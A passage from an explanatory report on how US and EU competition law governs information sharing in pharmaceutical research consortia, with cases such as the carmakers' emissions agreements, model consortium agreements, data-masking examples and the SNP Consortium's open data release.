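The U.S. Department of Justice answered on July 23, according to the summary in its *Business Reviews*. The companies could exchange information about their manufacturing facilities, capacity, raw materials and supplies, but would not exchange prices or the costs of inputs and production. Everything they shared had to be relevant to COVID-19 treatments. The department thought the plan would probably increase the supply of important treatments and speed up production, and that sharing such technical information was unlikely to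 lead to collusion.

Production capacity is normally among the most sensitive facts a company has, because a rival can use it to predict how much the company can sell. The US note to the OECD lists it with prices and business strategies as information that attracts close scrutiny. The department accepted the exchange here because the companies could hardly plan joint production without it. This fits the cooperative research statute, under which sharing the same fact may be acceptable in one project and dangerous in another, depending on whether the work requires it.

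The letter was also about manufacturing in an emergency, so it gives only limited support to an ordinary research consortium. An earlier letter is closer to routine drug development. In 2008 the department reviewed a plan by the CEO Roundtable on Cancer, a non-profit group, and the National Cancer Institute to publish model clauses for clinical trial contracts. The department did not object, because the clauses contained no prices and each party would decide independently whether to use them.

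Some distributors of medical supplies obtained stronger protection during the pandemic. In April 2020 the Justice Department told them that their cooperation was immune from antitrust enforcement where a federal agency compelled and supervised it. Few research consortia could claim this immunity. The NIH may help pay for a project and sit on its committees, but companies that joined voluntarily remain responsible for what they agree to.

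### How carmakers' joint research became an antitrust case

The clearest American warning about joint research comes from the car industry. In the 1950s, US carmakers began working together on devices to reduce smog-causing exhaust fumes, and agreed to share their patents on them. The subject seems ideal for cooperation, because cleaner air was good for everyone and few buyers at the time would have chosen a car for its pollution controls.

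In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the Automobile Manufacturers Association and the four largest US carmakers (General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors), alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution-control devices. According to the complaint, none would publicise a solution before the others, and all would install new equipment only on agreed dates. Under such an agreement, a company that invented a better device would have had little to gain from bringing it out early.

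The case ended without a trial that October in a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The companies admitted nothing, but they agreed not to restrain the development of pollution controls, not to exchange confidential information about them, and to license existing patents on the devices without royalties.

No court ruled on the evidence, so the case does not establish how much the companies delayed cleaner cars. But it does show that the government considered an agreement on how fast to introduce them unlawful, even if the companies were also sharing the cost of research on a public problem. A drug consortium could create the same legal problem if its members agreed that none of them would use a new safety test until the slowest was ready.

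Cases like this can be hard for anyone but the federal government to win. In 2026 a court dismissed Michigan's suit accusing four oil companies and their trade association of conspiring since 1979 to delay renewable energy. According to Skadden, the judge found that most of the alleged harms were too indirect and that the claim of lost innovation lacked sufficient legal support. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports a new suit alleging that leading AI developers coordinated to slow progress.

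### No known case against a drug research consortium

No US agency or private plaintiff appears to have publicly challenged a drug research consortium as such, though an investigation that ends without charges may never become public. Contreras and Vertinsky report that the agencies have dealt with competition in research mainly in merger cases. Almost all of the recent merger challenges over research competition involved drugs or biotechnology, so the agencies were clearly watching the industry.

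US antitrust agencies have responded favourably when drug companies asked in advance about cooperating. Examples include the letters on antibodies and trial contracts and a 2010 FTC opinion, cited in the US note to the OECD, on information sharing by Rx-360, a consortium of drug makers and their suppliers.

The lack of cases may mean that the consortia have mostly chosen safe subjects and taken sensible precautions. It may also mean that outsiders rarely find out enough to complain, or that the harm is too hard to prove, since nobody can identify the drug that a cancelled project would have produced. Without a case, no court has ruled on whether a joint search for drug targets, such as AMP's, would survive the rule of reason. European companies have had somewhat more guidance, because an EU regulation sets out conditions for exempting joint research.

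## What EU competition law lets rivals share

In the EU, a drug consortium must comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements between companies that prevent, restrict or distort competition. The prohibition covers contracts, decisions of trade associations and "concerted practices", in which companies have no agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of taking the risks of competing. The European Commission and national authorities enforce it.

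Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether a plan is lawful. To help them, the European Commission publishes guidelines on cooperation between competitors, known as the Horizontal Guidelines. The current version is *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023). Encouragement from a public authority does not make an agreement lawful. The EU helped to found and fund the Innovative Medicines Initiative, for instance, but the companies in it still had to comply with Article 101.

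### The prohibition and the four conditions

Some agreements restrict competition "by object", meaning they are harmful by nature, so nobody has to prove their effects. Price fixing is the usual example. For any other agreement, an authority must show that it has, or is likely to have, an appreciable harmful effect on something companies compete over, such as price, quality or innovation.

An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful if it meets four conditions:

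- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- The restrictions are indispensable to those gains.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefits.
- The companies do not gain the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

In the EU, unlike under the US rule of reason, harms and benefits are weighed only after someone has shown that the agreement restricts competition. The companies must then prove that they meet all four conditions, and the agreement is void if they fail any one of them.

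As in the United States, the companies' own savings do not count as a benefit. If two companies combined their research on a disease and one closed its own project, they would have to show that the joint project will probably get patients a drug sooner or is more likely to succeed, and that this makes up for the loss of a separate attempt.

### Why a single exchange can be unlawful

Article 101 rests on the principle that each company decides for itself how to compete. Exchanging commercially sensitive information therefore restricts competition by object if it could remove rivals' uncertainty about when and how a company will change its conduct. The European Commission lists past cases in this category, which involved exchanges of information on current and future prices, production capacity, sales forecasts, commercial strategy and future product features that matter to consumers.

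EU law also presumes that a company that learns such a fact and stays in the market takes it into account. Only one company has to speak, and a single meeting may be enough for the presumption to apply. The EU's Court of Justice accepted this in 2009, in a case about Dutch mobile phone operators that had met and discussed cutting the fees they paid to dealers.

The same reasoning could apply to a scientist who tells competitors at a consortium meeting that her company has delayed a phase 3 trial, because she has revealed a change in its plans to enter a market. Whether her remark is unlawful by object would depend on the context, including how many companies are working on similar drugs. But a rival that heard it could not defend itself just by showing that it promised nothing in return. It would need to rebut the presumption that it used the information, or show that it openly objected or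 reported the disclosure to the authorities.

### What the research exemption requires

The European Commission has decided in advance that certain joint research agreements normally meet the four conditions. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/1066* (2023) sets the terms of this "block exemption" and applies for 12 years from 1 July 2023. An agreement that meets those terms is lawful without further assessment, unless an authority later withdraws the exemption. The US cooperative research statute, by contrast, does not make a venture lawful.

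The exemption covers work from theoretical studies to testing and small-scale production. The companies can form a joint team, hire a third party or divide the tasks. Every member must get full access to the final results, including any patents and know-how, as soon as they are available. Members can charge one another for access, but the price must not be so high that it effectively prevents access. Universities and research institutes may agree to use the results only for further research.

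If the members intend to use the results separately, each must also have access to any of the others' existing know-how that is indispensable for doing so. Suppose a consortium develops a kidney test that works only with one member's secret method of preparing samples. That member would have to share the method, though it could charge a reasonable fee and keep the rest of its know-how private.

If two or more members are competitors, their combined market share must also be no more than 25% when they sign the agreement. The relevant market is the one for existing products that the research could improve or replace. A company with nothing on sale still counts as a competitor if it would probably enter that market within three years. Three companies with shares of 10%, 8% and 5% would qualify, but adding a fourth with 4% would put them over the limit. The agreement might still be lawful, but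 the companies would have to assess it themselves under Article 101.

For a safety consortium, the relevant product is probably the test, not the drugs. Ten companies that sell most of the world's medicines may sell no kidney tests, in which case the limit would not apply. It could apply if two diagnostics companies joined.

The exemption lasts as long as the research does. If the members also sell or license the results together, it continues for seven years after the first product reaches the EU market. After that, it continues while their combined market share is at or below 25%. If their share later rises above 25%, they keep the exemption for two more calendar years. For a product launched in March 2030, the seven years would end in March 2037. If the members first passed 25% in 2039, they would keep the exemption until the end of 2041.

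The whole agreement loses its exemption if it contains a clause known as a hardcore restriction. Members may not fix prices, limit output or sales, or turn away customers who approach them unprompted, although there are exceptions for products they exploit together. The agreement also may not stop a member from doing research in an unrelated field, or in the same field after the joint project ends.

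Members can therefore promise not to run a competing project in the same field while the joint work continues. In drug research such a promise could last for years, so a lawful agreement can still reduce the number of independent projects.

Two other kinds of clause lose the exemption, though the rest of the agreement may keep it. One forbids members to challenge relevant patents after the research ends, and the other forbids them to license the results to outsiders. The Commission objects to the first because a member may know better than anyone that a patent office granted a patent by mistake.

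### Companies competing to invent

The regulation is lenient toward companies that compete only in research. If they are developing something that would meet an entirely new demand, the 25% market-share limit does not apply, because there is no existing market in which to measure their shares. The European Commission gives the example of the first vaccine against a virus. The limit also does not apply to early research that is not yet closely tied to a specific product.

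The European Commission considers that cooperation on basic research, meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge of underlying phenomena, generally does not restrict competition. This comes close to giving "precompetitive" research a legal category. A public map of human genetic variation would probably count as basic research. A joint search for drug targets is a less certain case, because early research aimed at a particular use can still reduce competition to innovate.

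The Commission and national authorities can withdraw the exemption if an agreement substantially restricts competition in research. One sign is that there are few comparable independent projects in the field, though the regulation, unlike the former US safety zone for research, sets no figure.

The Commission illustrates the problem with two hypothetical companies developing the same new electronic component. Each has a prototype and expects to start selling in about 18 months, and nobody else is working on a substitute. They agree to develop only one prototype, hoping to finish in less than a year. The agreement is exempt at first because the component would create a new market. But it ends competition between the only two developers at a late stage, so the Commission considers it likely to restrict competition in innovation, which could justify withdrawing the exemption.

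Two companies with the only late-stage drugs for an untreated disease would be in much the same position. If several other companies had comparable drugs when the two combined their projects, the agreement would be much safer legally. It would generally remain lawful even if those drugs later failed, because the partners may have no practical way to revive a project they abandoned years earlier.

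Withdrawing the exemption affects only the future, so members would not be liable for the period when the agreement was exempt. Withdrawal also appears to be rare. The two withdrawals the Commission cites, from the early 1990s, concerned ice cream and car distribution, not research.

### What the earlier rules offered

Many European consortia worked under an earlier version of these rules. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the previous research regulation had been in force since 1 January 2011 and had the same 25% limit and seven-year period for joint exploitation. Many of the Innovative Medicines Initiative's later projects started under it, including the European Lead Factory, which pooled secret compound libraries.

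The Commission's guidelines from the same month also suited early research, since they treated much cooperation far from the product stage as outside the prohibition. Apart from cartels, they classed an exchange of information as a restriction by object only if it revealed an individual company's intended prices or quantities. Companies that shared toxicity results or trial methods could therefore expect the Commission to look at the actual effects of the exchange.

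The 2023 list of risky exchanges is longer than the 2011 list and includes strategy and product features. The change may be smaller than it looks because, according to Mondaq's *Overview Of The EU Commission's Guidance On Information Exchange* (2023), the Commission rewrote that chapter to take account of the Court of Justice's existing case law. An older consortium that relied only on the 2011 text could have underestimated its risk. Research agreements already in force that met the old regulation's conditions had until 30 June 2025 to meet the new ones.

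### Which information is sensitive

The European Commission considers information sensitive if a company in a competitive market would need to protect it to keep or improve its position. Besides prices and costs, this can include customers, capacity and plans to enter or leave a market. General technical questions, such as standards and health and safety, are usually not sensitive. Neither are scientific data that benefit consumers and reveal nothing about strategy. Most of what a safety consortium needs should fit that description, as long as nobody can use the data to work out which of a member's drugs has problems.

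Older information is safer to share, but there is no fixed cut-off. In past cases the Commission treated company data more than a year old as historical. It now compares the information's age with that of the data companies in the industry use to make decisions. Drug projects can last more than a decade, so a toxicity result from four years ago could still be sensitive if the compound is in trials.

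Aggregated figures are safer to share when readers cannot trace them to particular companies. They can still harm competition in a market with very few sellers. If three companies have secretly agreed on a price, they can infer from a fall in the average price that someone has cheated, even if they cannot tell who. Raw data may be less sensitive than finished analysis, particularly if each company processes the data by its own method.

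Information that everyone can easily obtain is usually not sensitive. But issuing a signal to rivals as a press release does not by itself make it lawful. The Commission gives the example of companies that keep publishing their research costs with no apparent benefit to consumers, which may restrict competition where there are few competitors and newcomers face high barriers. Privately exchanging information that is already partly public can also be unlawful if the private version is more detailed or more frequent.

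A consortium can also harm competition by denying outsiders access to its data. In a 2022 decision on a database shared by Irish insurers, the Commission found that the participants made up 98% of the market. Companies without access to such a database may struggle to compete. The usual remedy is to admit others on fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. The consortium can still charge for access and require newcomers to contribute their own data.

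### Clean teams and trustees

Companies that need to exchange sensitive information can restrict it to a clean team, a small group of employees who have no part in commercial operations and work under strict confidentiality rules. Clean teams come from mergers, where the two sides have to examine each other's business before they combine, but companies can use them in any kind of cooperation, according to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*. In a drug company, the team should probably also exclude the people who decide which compounds to pursue.

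Another option is a trustee, an independent third party that collects the information, checks it and returns only combined results. In a data pool, each member should normally see only its own data and the combined results. The pool should collect no more than its purpose requires.

A trustee that helps companies collude can be liable too. In 2015 the Court of Justice upheld a decision against AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for cartels in a market where it sold nothing.

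The European Commission recommends that rivals check the agenda before a meeting, bring a competition lawyer if necessary and keep accurate minutes. If someone discloses sensitive information, the others should object at once and have the objection recorded. If the discussion continues, they should leave and make clear why.

### The carmakers' agreement on cleaner exhausts

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for restricting competition in exhaust-cleaning technology. Daimler also took part but was not fined because it had revealed the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, with no accusation of price fixing.

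Five carmakers (Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen and Volkswagen's Audi and Porsche brands) had been holding technical meetings about diesel engines. They were working on systems that inject a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Cars that use more AdBlue can clean their exhaust more thoroughly, but they need a larger tank or more frequent refills.

The companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel between refills. They also reached an understanding that none would clean its exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. This assured each company that no competitor would win customers with a cleaner car.

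The Commission objected to only some of the engineers' joint work. It told the companies that they could standardise the opening through which drivers fill the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the fluid and jointly develop dosing software. This work made the technology easier to use but did not determine how well any company's cars would perform.

The facts resemble the US carmakers' case of 1969, but here the companies acknowledged their part in the cartel, which makes the decision a much firmer precedent for any industry that cooperates on safety. Drug companies could jointly develop a test for heart damage and standardise how laboratories run it, but they could not agree not to screen their drugs more thoroughly than regulators require.

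### The 2020 letter to medicine makers

The Commission sometimes tells companies in advance, in a "comfort letter", that a plan does not appear to break the rules. On 8 April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it sent one to Medicines for Europe, which represents makers of generic and similar off-patent drugs. Hospitals risked running out of intensive care medicines, and manufacturers wanted to coordinate production and supply. The Commission accepted the plan as long as the cooperation was temporary and limited to what was needed to prevent shortages.

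The European Commission's 2023 guidelines include a hypothetical case in which an association of medical manufacturers wants to collect data on demand, stocks and production capacity to prevent shortages. The Commission suggests that a consultancy receive each company's figures under a non-disclosure agreement and return only combined data. If the companies strictly need to share more, for instance to decide which factory should switch products, they should document the exchange and avoid discussing prices. All manufacturers of the product should be able to join, including those outside the association. The exchanges should stop once the risk of shortages is no longer urgent.

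These safeguards are a useful model for handling capacity data. But the comfort letter, like the US letter to six antibody makers, is of limited help to an ordinary research consortium.

### One toxicity database under both systems

Suppose eight drug companies pool animal toxicity results for compounds they abandoned at least five years ago. Together, they make 60% of drug sales for some diseases. A trustee holds the records, removes the compounds' names and full structures, and develops software that predicts liver damage. Every member receives the software, and outsiders can buy it on fair terms.

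| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Rule of reason under the cooperative research statute | Probably exempt as joint research |
| Effect of the 60% share | Relevant to market power, but does not remove the statute's protection | Probably none at first, if the members do not sell competing software |
| Filing | Notice within 90 days to limit damages to actual losses | None |
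| Members' access to results | No fixed rule | Full access required |
| Time limit | None in the statute | Seven years after the software's release, then a 25% limit on its market share |

The database should be lawful in both systems. The EU exemption gives the companies more certainty, but only if the arrangement counts as joint research. If they exchanged records and developed nothing, the Commission would probably assess the arrangement as an information exchange, without the exemption. The companies could still use the US statute, which expressly covers exchanging research information.

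The European Commission discusses a similar situation, in which EU legislation lets companies share data to reduce animal testing. The companies must not reveal their market strategy or share more technical detail than the legislation requires, and they should use combined figures or ranges where possible.

A mistaken disclosure could be more serious in the EU than in the United States. Suppose a company submits a recent result for a drug still in development, and the trustee passes it on with the company's name. A US plaintiff would normally have to show that the disclosure harmed competition. The European Commission could argue that it revealed the company's future plans and was unlawful by object, whether or not any rival changed its behavior.

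## How agreements defined what members share and what stays out

A scientist sending a spreadsheet to a rival company cannot tell from competition law alone which columns to delete. In both the United States and Europe, the answer depends partly on what the joint project needs, and the members define the project in their agreement. The scope clause is the part of the agreement that states what members will share and what they may not, though its terms can be spread across a statement of purpose, definitions, a list of each member's contributions, and rules on use and confidentiality.

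Only some of the terms of these agreements are public. The European drug industry publishes template agreements, but they leave blanks for the project's objectives and each member's contributions. US ventures that notify the government under the cooperative research statute have public summaries, but these are only a paragraph or two long. The agreement of the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium does not appear to be public, so the evidence for its terms comes from announcements and from the Critical Path Institute, which runs the consortium.

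### Testing one another's methods

The FDA announced the consortium in March 2006 as a way for companies to share laboratory methods they had developed internally. The full announcement, in Drug Discovery Online's *FDA And The Critical Path Institute Announce Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* (2006), gives the number of drug companies as five but lists eight, along with SRI International, a research institute. Three months later, nearly a dozen large companies had joined, according to the Pink Sheet's *Critical Collaborators*.

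Each company had its own tests for predicting whether a drug would harm people, but these were of limited value to the FDA because no independent party had checked them. So the members agreed to share the details of their methods with one another, and each would try another member's method to see whether it gave the same results in a different laboratory. The Critical Path Institute would collect and summarise the comparisons for the FDA, which advised the consortium but was not a member. Companies could patent methods they developed together, provided they gave the other members access.

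This was a good place to start because the companies gave up little. A description of how to measure a protein in rat urine reveals nothing about which drugs they are developing.

In the presentation *Why Medical Product Development Has Special Requirements*, Woosley (2010), then head of the Critical Path Institute, listed what companies could share, including methods for testing safety and efficacy, common definitions for data, performance standards and knowledge of diseases. In the process he described, members signed a legal agreement and then wrote a "work scope document" before working groups began sharing methods and results. A general contract could therefore stay the same while members wrote a narrower scope for each piece of work.

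The laboratories needed compounds that damage organs to evaluate tests for organ damage, and they could often use chemicals already well known to toxicologists. Critical Path Institute's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* describes studies of four small RNA molecules that leak into the blood when a drug injures the pancreas. To study damage to the cells that make digestive enzymes, members used about ten named treatments, including the amino acid L-arginine and a mixture containing alcohol. Streptozotocin was the only chemical named for damage to the cells that make insulin.

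Members of both groups also tested their own compounds, which the public account describes only as "proprietary drug candidates". These were probably most useful for the insulin-making cells, where the evidence would otherwise have come from one well-known poison. The account reports that the test also detected damage from drug candidates, but it does not identify the drugs or their owners. Whether members shared more with one another inside the working group does not appear to be public.

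### Stating the purpose

The other parts of the agreement depend on the statement of purpose. Members can ask only for data the project needs, and they have to know what the project is before they can say which data those are.

The Pistoia Alliance's purpose is on public record because it filed a notice in May 2009. Its founding parties were four drug companies and six suppliers, mostly of software. According to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2009), they planned to streamline "non-competitive elements" of drug discovery by agreeing on common terms and data standards, and to test whether products complied with them. That description is specific enough to include a standard way of recording a chemical experiment but exclude the result of any particular experiment.

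However, the notice ends with "such other activities as may from time to time be appropriate" to further the same goals. This wording saves members from filing again over every small change, but it doesn't help a scientist decide a doubtful case. It may not help a lawyer much either, because the limit on damages covers only conduct within the notice, and a court might not accept that such general words cover a very different project.

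European projects state their objectives in a grant agreement annex that describes the work in detail. The *Model Consortium Agreement for IHI actions* (2025), from the European drug industry federation EFPIA, classifies everything a project produces according to those objectives. IHI is the Innovative Health Initiative, the successor to the Innovative Medicines Initiative.

### What members bring and what they produce

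The European template sorts knowledge by when and where a member produced it. The examples in this table are from a hypothetical project to find a urine test for kidney damage.

| Class | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Knowledge a member had before joining, if the members list it as needed | An existing method for measuring a protein in urine |
| Additional data | Knowledge a member produces outside the project after it begins, and provides for use in it | A new rat study the member ran for its own drug |
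| Action Objective Results | What the project produces within its stated objectives | Evidence that the protein rises when the kidney is injured |
| Sideground Results | What the project produces outside those objectives | A better way to store any urine sample |

Background, which is everything a company knew before joining, is the most important class for protecting its compounds. It stays out unless the members identify it in an appendix. A company that has 2,000 animal studies and lists 12 has no duty to share the other 1,988 as background. It also does not have to foresee every secret that might need protecting, as it would if the agreement covered everything except listed exclusions.

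According to the IPR Helpdesk, an EU advice service, members of an Innovative Medicines Initiative project kept ownership of the Background they listed. The other members got rights to use it under stated conditions.

The Innovative Medicines Initiative's original intellectual property policy (2007) and an earlier EFPIA template (2016) excluded Sideground, meaning findings made during a project but outside its objectives, from the project's results. The 2025 template counts it as one kind of result. Under all three, members have a reason to argue over the wording of the objectives. If the project is to find "a urine test for kidney damage in rats", a discovery about human kidneys is probably Sideground. If the members delete "in rats", the same discovery falls within the objectives.

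The 2016 template opened with a list of provisions that participants could not negotiate, including all the definitions concerning intellectual property. Companies could still negotiate what to put in each defined class. Fixing the definitions must have saved time in a programme with many separate consortia.

### What the exclusion lists cover

Organisations also list subjects that members must not discuss, because a list of permitted contributions works less well for conversation than for files. Somebody has to decide to send a file, but a scientist can mention a delayed trial over lunch without checking the list.

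BSR's *Antitrust and Competition Law Policy* lists information that companies should not share, including prices, discounts, target profit margins, intended bids, production capacity, and unannounced research or marketing plans. BSR runs collaborations among companies on social and environmental problems, not drug research, but the same exclusions would suit a drug consortium.

Most safety research doesn't require prices, costs or marketing plans, so a consortium can ban members from sharing them, except for the budgets of shared studies, without harming the research. Compound identities, structures and pipeline plans are harder to exclude because toxicologists have good reasons to ask what a compound is, what it does in the body and how long patients will take it. A consortium therefore has to decide how much of this information its project requires, since a flat ban may make some projects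 useless.

Agreements need these exclusions even if they have a confidentiality clause. In the 2025 template, information is confidential only if its owner identifies it as confidential when disclosing it. If the owner does this only orally, it must confirm this in writing within 30 days. The clause protects the owner against a leak or misuse. But if a company tells a rival its planned launch date for a drug, marking the document "confidential" does not remove the harm to competition, because the harm comes from the rival knowing the date.

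### Use, duration and independent research

The template also distinguishes between two ways members may use the results. "Research Use" includes using a result as a tool to develop one's own drugs, even for profit. "Direct Exploitation" means selling the result itself or developing it for sale, and different terms apply to it. For example, a company may use the new kidney test in trials of its arthritis drug as Research Use, but selling the test as a diagnostic kit is Direct Exploitation.

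The template expressly lets each member run independent projects on the same subject, although EU law would allow a temporary ban on competing projects. This freedom is better for competition because a member that thinks the consortium has chosen the wrong protein can keep studying another. But that member can use the others' confidential information in its own project only as far as the agreement permits.

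The agreement takes effect at the same time as the grant. Anything a member learns in its own laboratories after that date does not count as Background and stays out of the project unless the member provides it. A company can therefore join a five-year project without promising to share its own discoveries from those years.

A member that has supplied data can ask the recipient to return or destroy them, unless the recipient still needs them to exercise its rights under the agreement. The recipient must keep the data confidential even after deleting the files.

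### Changing the scope later

A project's scope has to change as the science does. Under the 2025 template, members must agree to amendments in writing. Details can be changed more easily through the project's data management plan, which can set the terms on which members contribute and use data. Any update to the plan becomes part of the agreement. The plan remains subject to the agreement's other provisions, so in principle nobody can use it to add a category of data that the agreement keeps out. A series of small updates could still change a good deal, so members would need to read them as carefully as the original contract.

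EFPIA and its partners also revise the template. MedTech Europe's *Model Consortium Agreement for IHI actions* (2022) was version 1, and the July 2025 text is version 3. Version 3 restricts transfers of large sets of Americans' health and genetic data to certain countries, following a US rule of January 2025.

The Pistoia Alliance's membership has changed more than its purpose. In 2025, the Department of Justice (2025) recorded changes in the alliance's membership but none in its planned activity. The alliance was still notifying the government of new and departing members in January 2026, according to the department's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2026).

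Two consortia that want to combine their work may need a further contract, because a company that agreed to share data with known rivals in one group has not agreed to share them with the members of another. The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium signed a separate agreement with SAFE-T, a European project on the same kinds of tests, when the two decided to cooperate, according to Critical Path Institute's *Leading US and European Medical Public-Private Partnerships Announce Agreement*.

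### One animal study, field by field

Suppose a consortium wants to know whether a protein in urine reveals kidney damage earlier than the usual blood tests. One member has a suitable rat study of an arthritis drug it is developing. The table shows a reasonable way to prepare its report of the study for the other members. The company and its drug are invented, and a real consortium might decide some of these points differently.

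| Field | Entry in the company's report | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Rats, ten per group | Shared | Members cannot compare studies without it, and rats are a common choice |
| Dose | 20, 60 and 200 mg per kg of body weight, daily for 14 days | Masked as 1, 3 and 10 times the lowest dose | Exact doses hint at the drug's strength and the dose planned for people |
| Kidney findings | Damage at the two higher doses | Shared | The urine test has to detect this damage |
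| Findings in other organs | Changes in muscle and lymph nodes | Masked as "injury elsewhere: yes" | Other injuries may affect the test, but the full pattern may point to the target |
| Structure | Complete | Withheld and replaced by a code | Rivals could design similar compounds |
| Target | A protein in immune cells | Withheld | The company's choice of target is secret |
| Intended use | Rheumatoid arthritis | Withheld | It shows which rivals the drug would compete with |
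| Development status | Phase 1, paused | Withheld | Rivals could change their own timing |

The company would also share the protein measurements themselves, since they are the reason for the exercise.

The row on other organs is the most difficult. Standard blood tests for liver damage, for example, measure enzymes that injured muscle also releases, so the consortium worked on a more specific liver marker. If the company hid the muscle injury completely, the other members might draw the wrong conclusion about the urine test. If it described every organ, an expert on arthritis drugs might recognise the type of drug. Saying only that there was injury elsewhere is a compromise, and members may have to ask which organ if the results look odd.

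Masking also makes the study harder to check, because another laboratory can't repeat an experiment with "compound 7" as it could one with streptozotocin. The members would have to trust the owner's results or persuade the owner to send a coded sample that they promise not to analyse. This is a good reason to use well-known chemicals wherever possible and treat the secret compounds as supporting evidence.

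How an agreement treats each data field depends on the project's purpose. Members developing a urine test can leave out a drug's chemical structure because the test works the same way whatever the structure is, but a project to predict toxicity from structure needs it. eTOX, the European project mentioned earlier, faced this difficulty. According to *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology*, scientists at several companies realised in 2008 that together they held the largest collection of unpublished, high-quality animal toxicity data. The companies had not routinely published it because the research was confidential.

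Projects of this kind can collect structures only from old or abandoned compounds, or they can share something derived from the structures instead. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* (Rodríguez-Belenguer, Amberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how four drug and chemical companies each built a model to predict whether a chemical causes mutations, then exchanged the models and kept the structures private. The combined models covered more kinds of chemicals and predicted better than a single company's model.

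### Working out what a company withheld

Even a carefully masked report can reveal a compound when a rival combines several of its details with public information. Suppose the members of a consortium have 48 drugs in trials between them, all listed in public registers. A masked report describes a drug that injures the kidney in dogs after nine months of daily tablets. Companies usually run such long studies only for drugs that patients will take for months or years, which leaves 20 candidates, 11 of them tablets. If only one of the 11 recently had an unexplained pause in its trial, the rival can make a good guess at which drug the report describes.

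Removing the company's name from a study provides only limited anonymity in a small group. If three members make arthritis drugs and two have said that the study is not theirs, the other members know it belongs to the third. Combining several companies' results does not help when only one company has a compound that causes the injury being studied, and such cases are often the most valuable for testing a new method.

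The scope documents can also hint at what a company is working on. When a company lists its Background, it tells the other members that it has, say, a method for detecting damage to the insulin-making cells, and they may wonder why it developed one. A company that presses for a new working group on the pancreas may raise the same question. The safest response is to describe contributions in general terms, but the more general the description, the harder it is for members to know what they have a right to use.

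No agreement can list every combination of facts that might identify a compound, because the risk depends on what rivals already know, and that keeps changing. Requiring someone outside the member companies to review each report before release is more useful than adding to the list of forbidden fields. The reviewer still needs to know the industry well enough to notice when facts that are harmless separately would together identify a drug.

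### What scientists cannot forget

Scientists can remember what was in a file after it is deleted. For example, a chemist might learn in a working group that a rival's compound with a certain chemical group injured the kidney. Six months later, she advises her own company to drop a similar compound. She may be using the rival's information or may have reached the same view from her own results, and she may not be sure which.

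Confidentiality clauses separate a company's own knowledge from what it learns from partners mainly by defining what is not confidential. A US Public Health Service agreement for joint research with outside partners, for example, excludes information that the recipient already knew or created without using what the other side provided. A company should not lose the right to its own ideas by attending a meeting, but it can be difficult to prove which ideas were its own. Laboratory notebooks can show that a company made a compound before the meeting, but they are much less likely to show why it decided not to make one.

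The same agreement also excludes information about potential hazards in producing, handling or using the subject of the research. This seems right for safety work, because patients are better off if the chemist acts on what she has learned about a dangerous chemical group. The 2025 European template addresses part of the problem by giving members rights to use the project's results in their own drug research, so a scientist who remembers a result can use it within those rights.

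The remaining information is what the scientist had no need to know, such as the target, the disease or the state of the rival's trial. A promise not to use this information offers weak protection, because she cannot plan her own project as though she had never heard that a competitor's had stopped. A company can use a clean team, but the scientists who understand a toxicity problem best are often the ones who advise on which compounds to pursue. Members are therefore better protected if nobody discloses such facts.

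## How patent and publication rules kept members and outsiders on equal terms

A scope clause defines what members contribute to a joint project, but members must also decide who gets the results, when, and whether anyone may patent them. Suppose ten companies develop a safety test that saves a year of work on every new drug. If they keep it to themselves, each gains a year on every company that stayed out, and a small competitor may give up. If they publish it, outsiders can start using it that day.

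Contreras and Vertinsky recommend that consortia release their data and intellectual property freely and without undue delay, which keeps members and non-members on an equal footing. They think quick release may also ease some of the concern about consortia that limit who can join. A large company can still benefit more because it has more chemists to act on a result, but with equal access, the consortium does not add to that advantage.

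### The SNP Consortium's free map

The SNP Consortium set the pattern. *New Paradigms in Industry* (Morgan, 2003) describes it from inside the Wellcome Trust, which helped fund it. Drug companies wanted a map of SNPs, single-letter differences in DNA, because these might help explain why some people get a disease or react badly to a drug. Glaxo estimated that a reasonable first map, with 150,000 SNPs, would cost it about $250 million, and every other company would have needed its own.

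The companies first joined together to share that cost, and the possibility of charitable money came later. Morgan says public release appealed to them partly because a group of companies that produced information only for one another could get into trouble under US antitrust law. They also had a scientific motive. According to *Genomics in the public domain*, members expected some future products to depend on genetic tests that predict a patient's response to a drug. They hoped regulators would more readily approve those products if the tests used public markers, which other scientists could check.

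The ten companies that founded the consortium with the Wellcome Trust in 1999 were Bayer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoechst Marion Roussel, Hoffmann-La Roche, Monsanto, Novartis, Pfizer, SmithKline Beecham and Zeneca. IBM joined that November, as did Motorola, which wanted to put SNPs on chips. Anyone who contributed the required money and other resources could join.

Accounts differ on who paid what. Contreras and Vertinsky cite a report that each drug company gave $3 million, and Russo, in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, puts the Wellcome Trust's share at $14 million. Those figures add up to $44 million, the budget Morgan gives. California Healthline's *HUMAN GENOME*, a press digest from the launch, reports $25 million from the companies and $20 million from the trust.

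The consortium planned to find up to 300,000 SNPs in two years and map at least half of them. By May 2000 it had identified 102,719, according to BioCentury's *SNP consortium update* (2000). By 2001 researchers had catalogued 1.4 million. Morgan calls this a spectacular success and contrasts the $44 million budget with Glaxo's $250 million. The comparison is a little unfair to Glaxo, because the publicly funded Human Genome Project supplied far more data than anyone had expected. But even the consortium's original target matched Glaxo's 150,000 mapped SNPs for less than a fifth of the money, and the members shared the cost.

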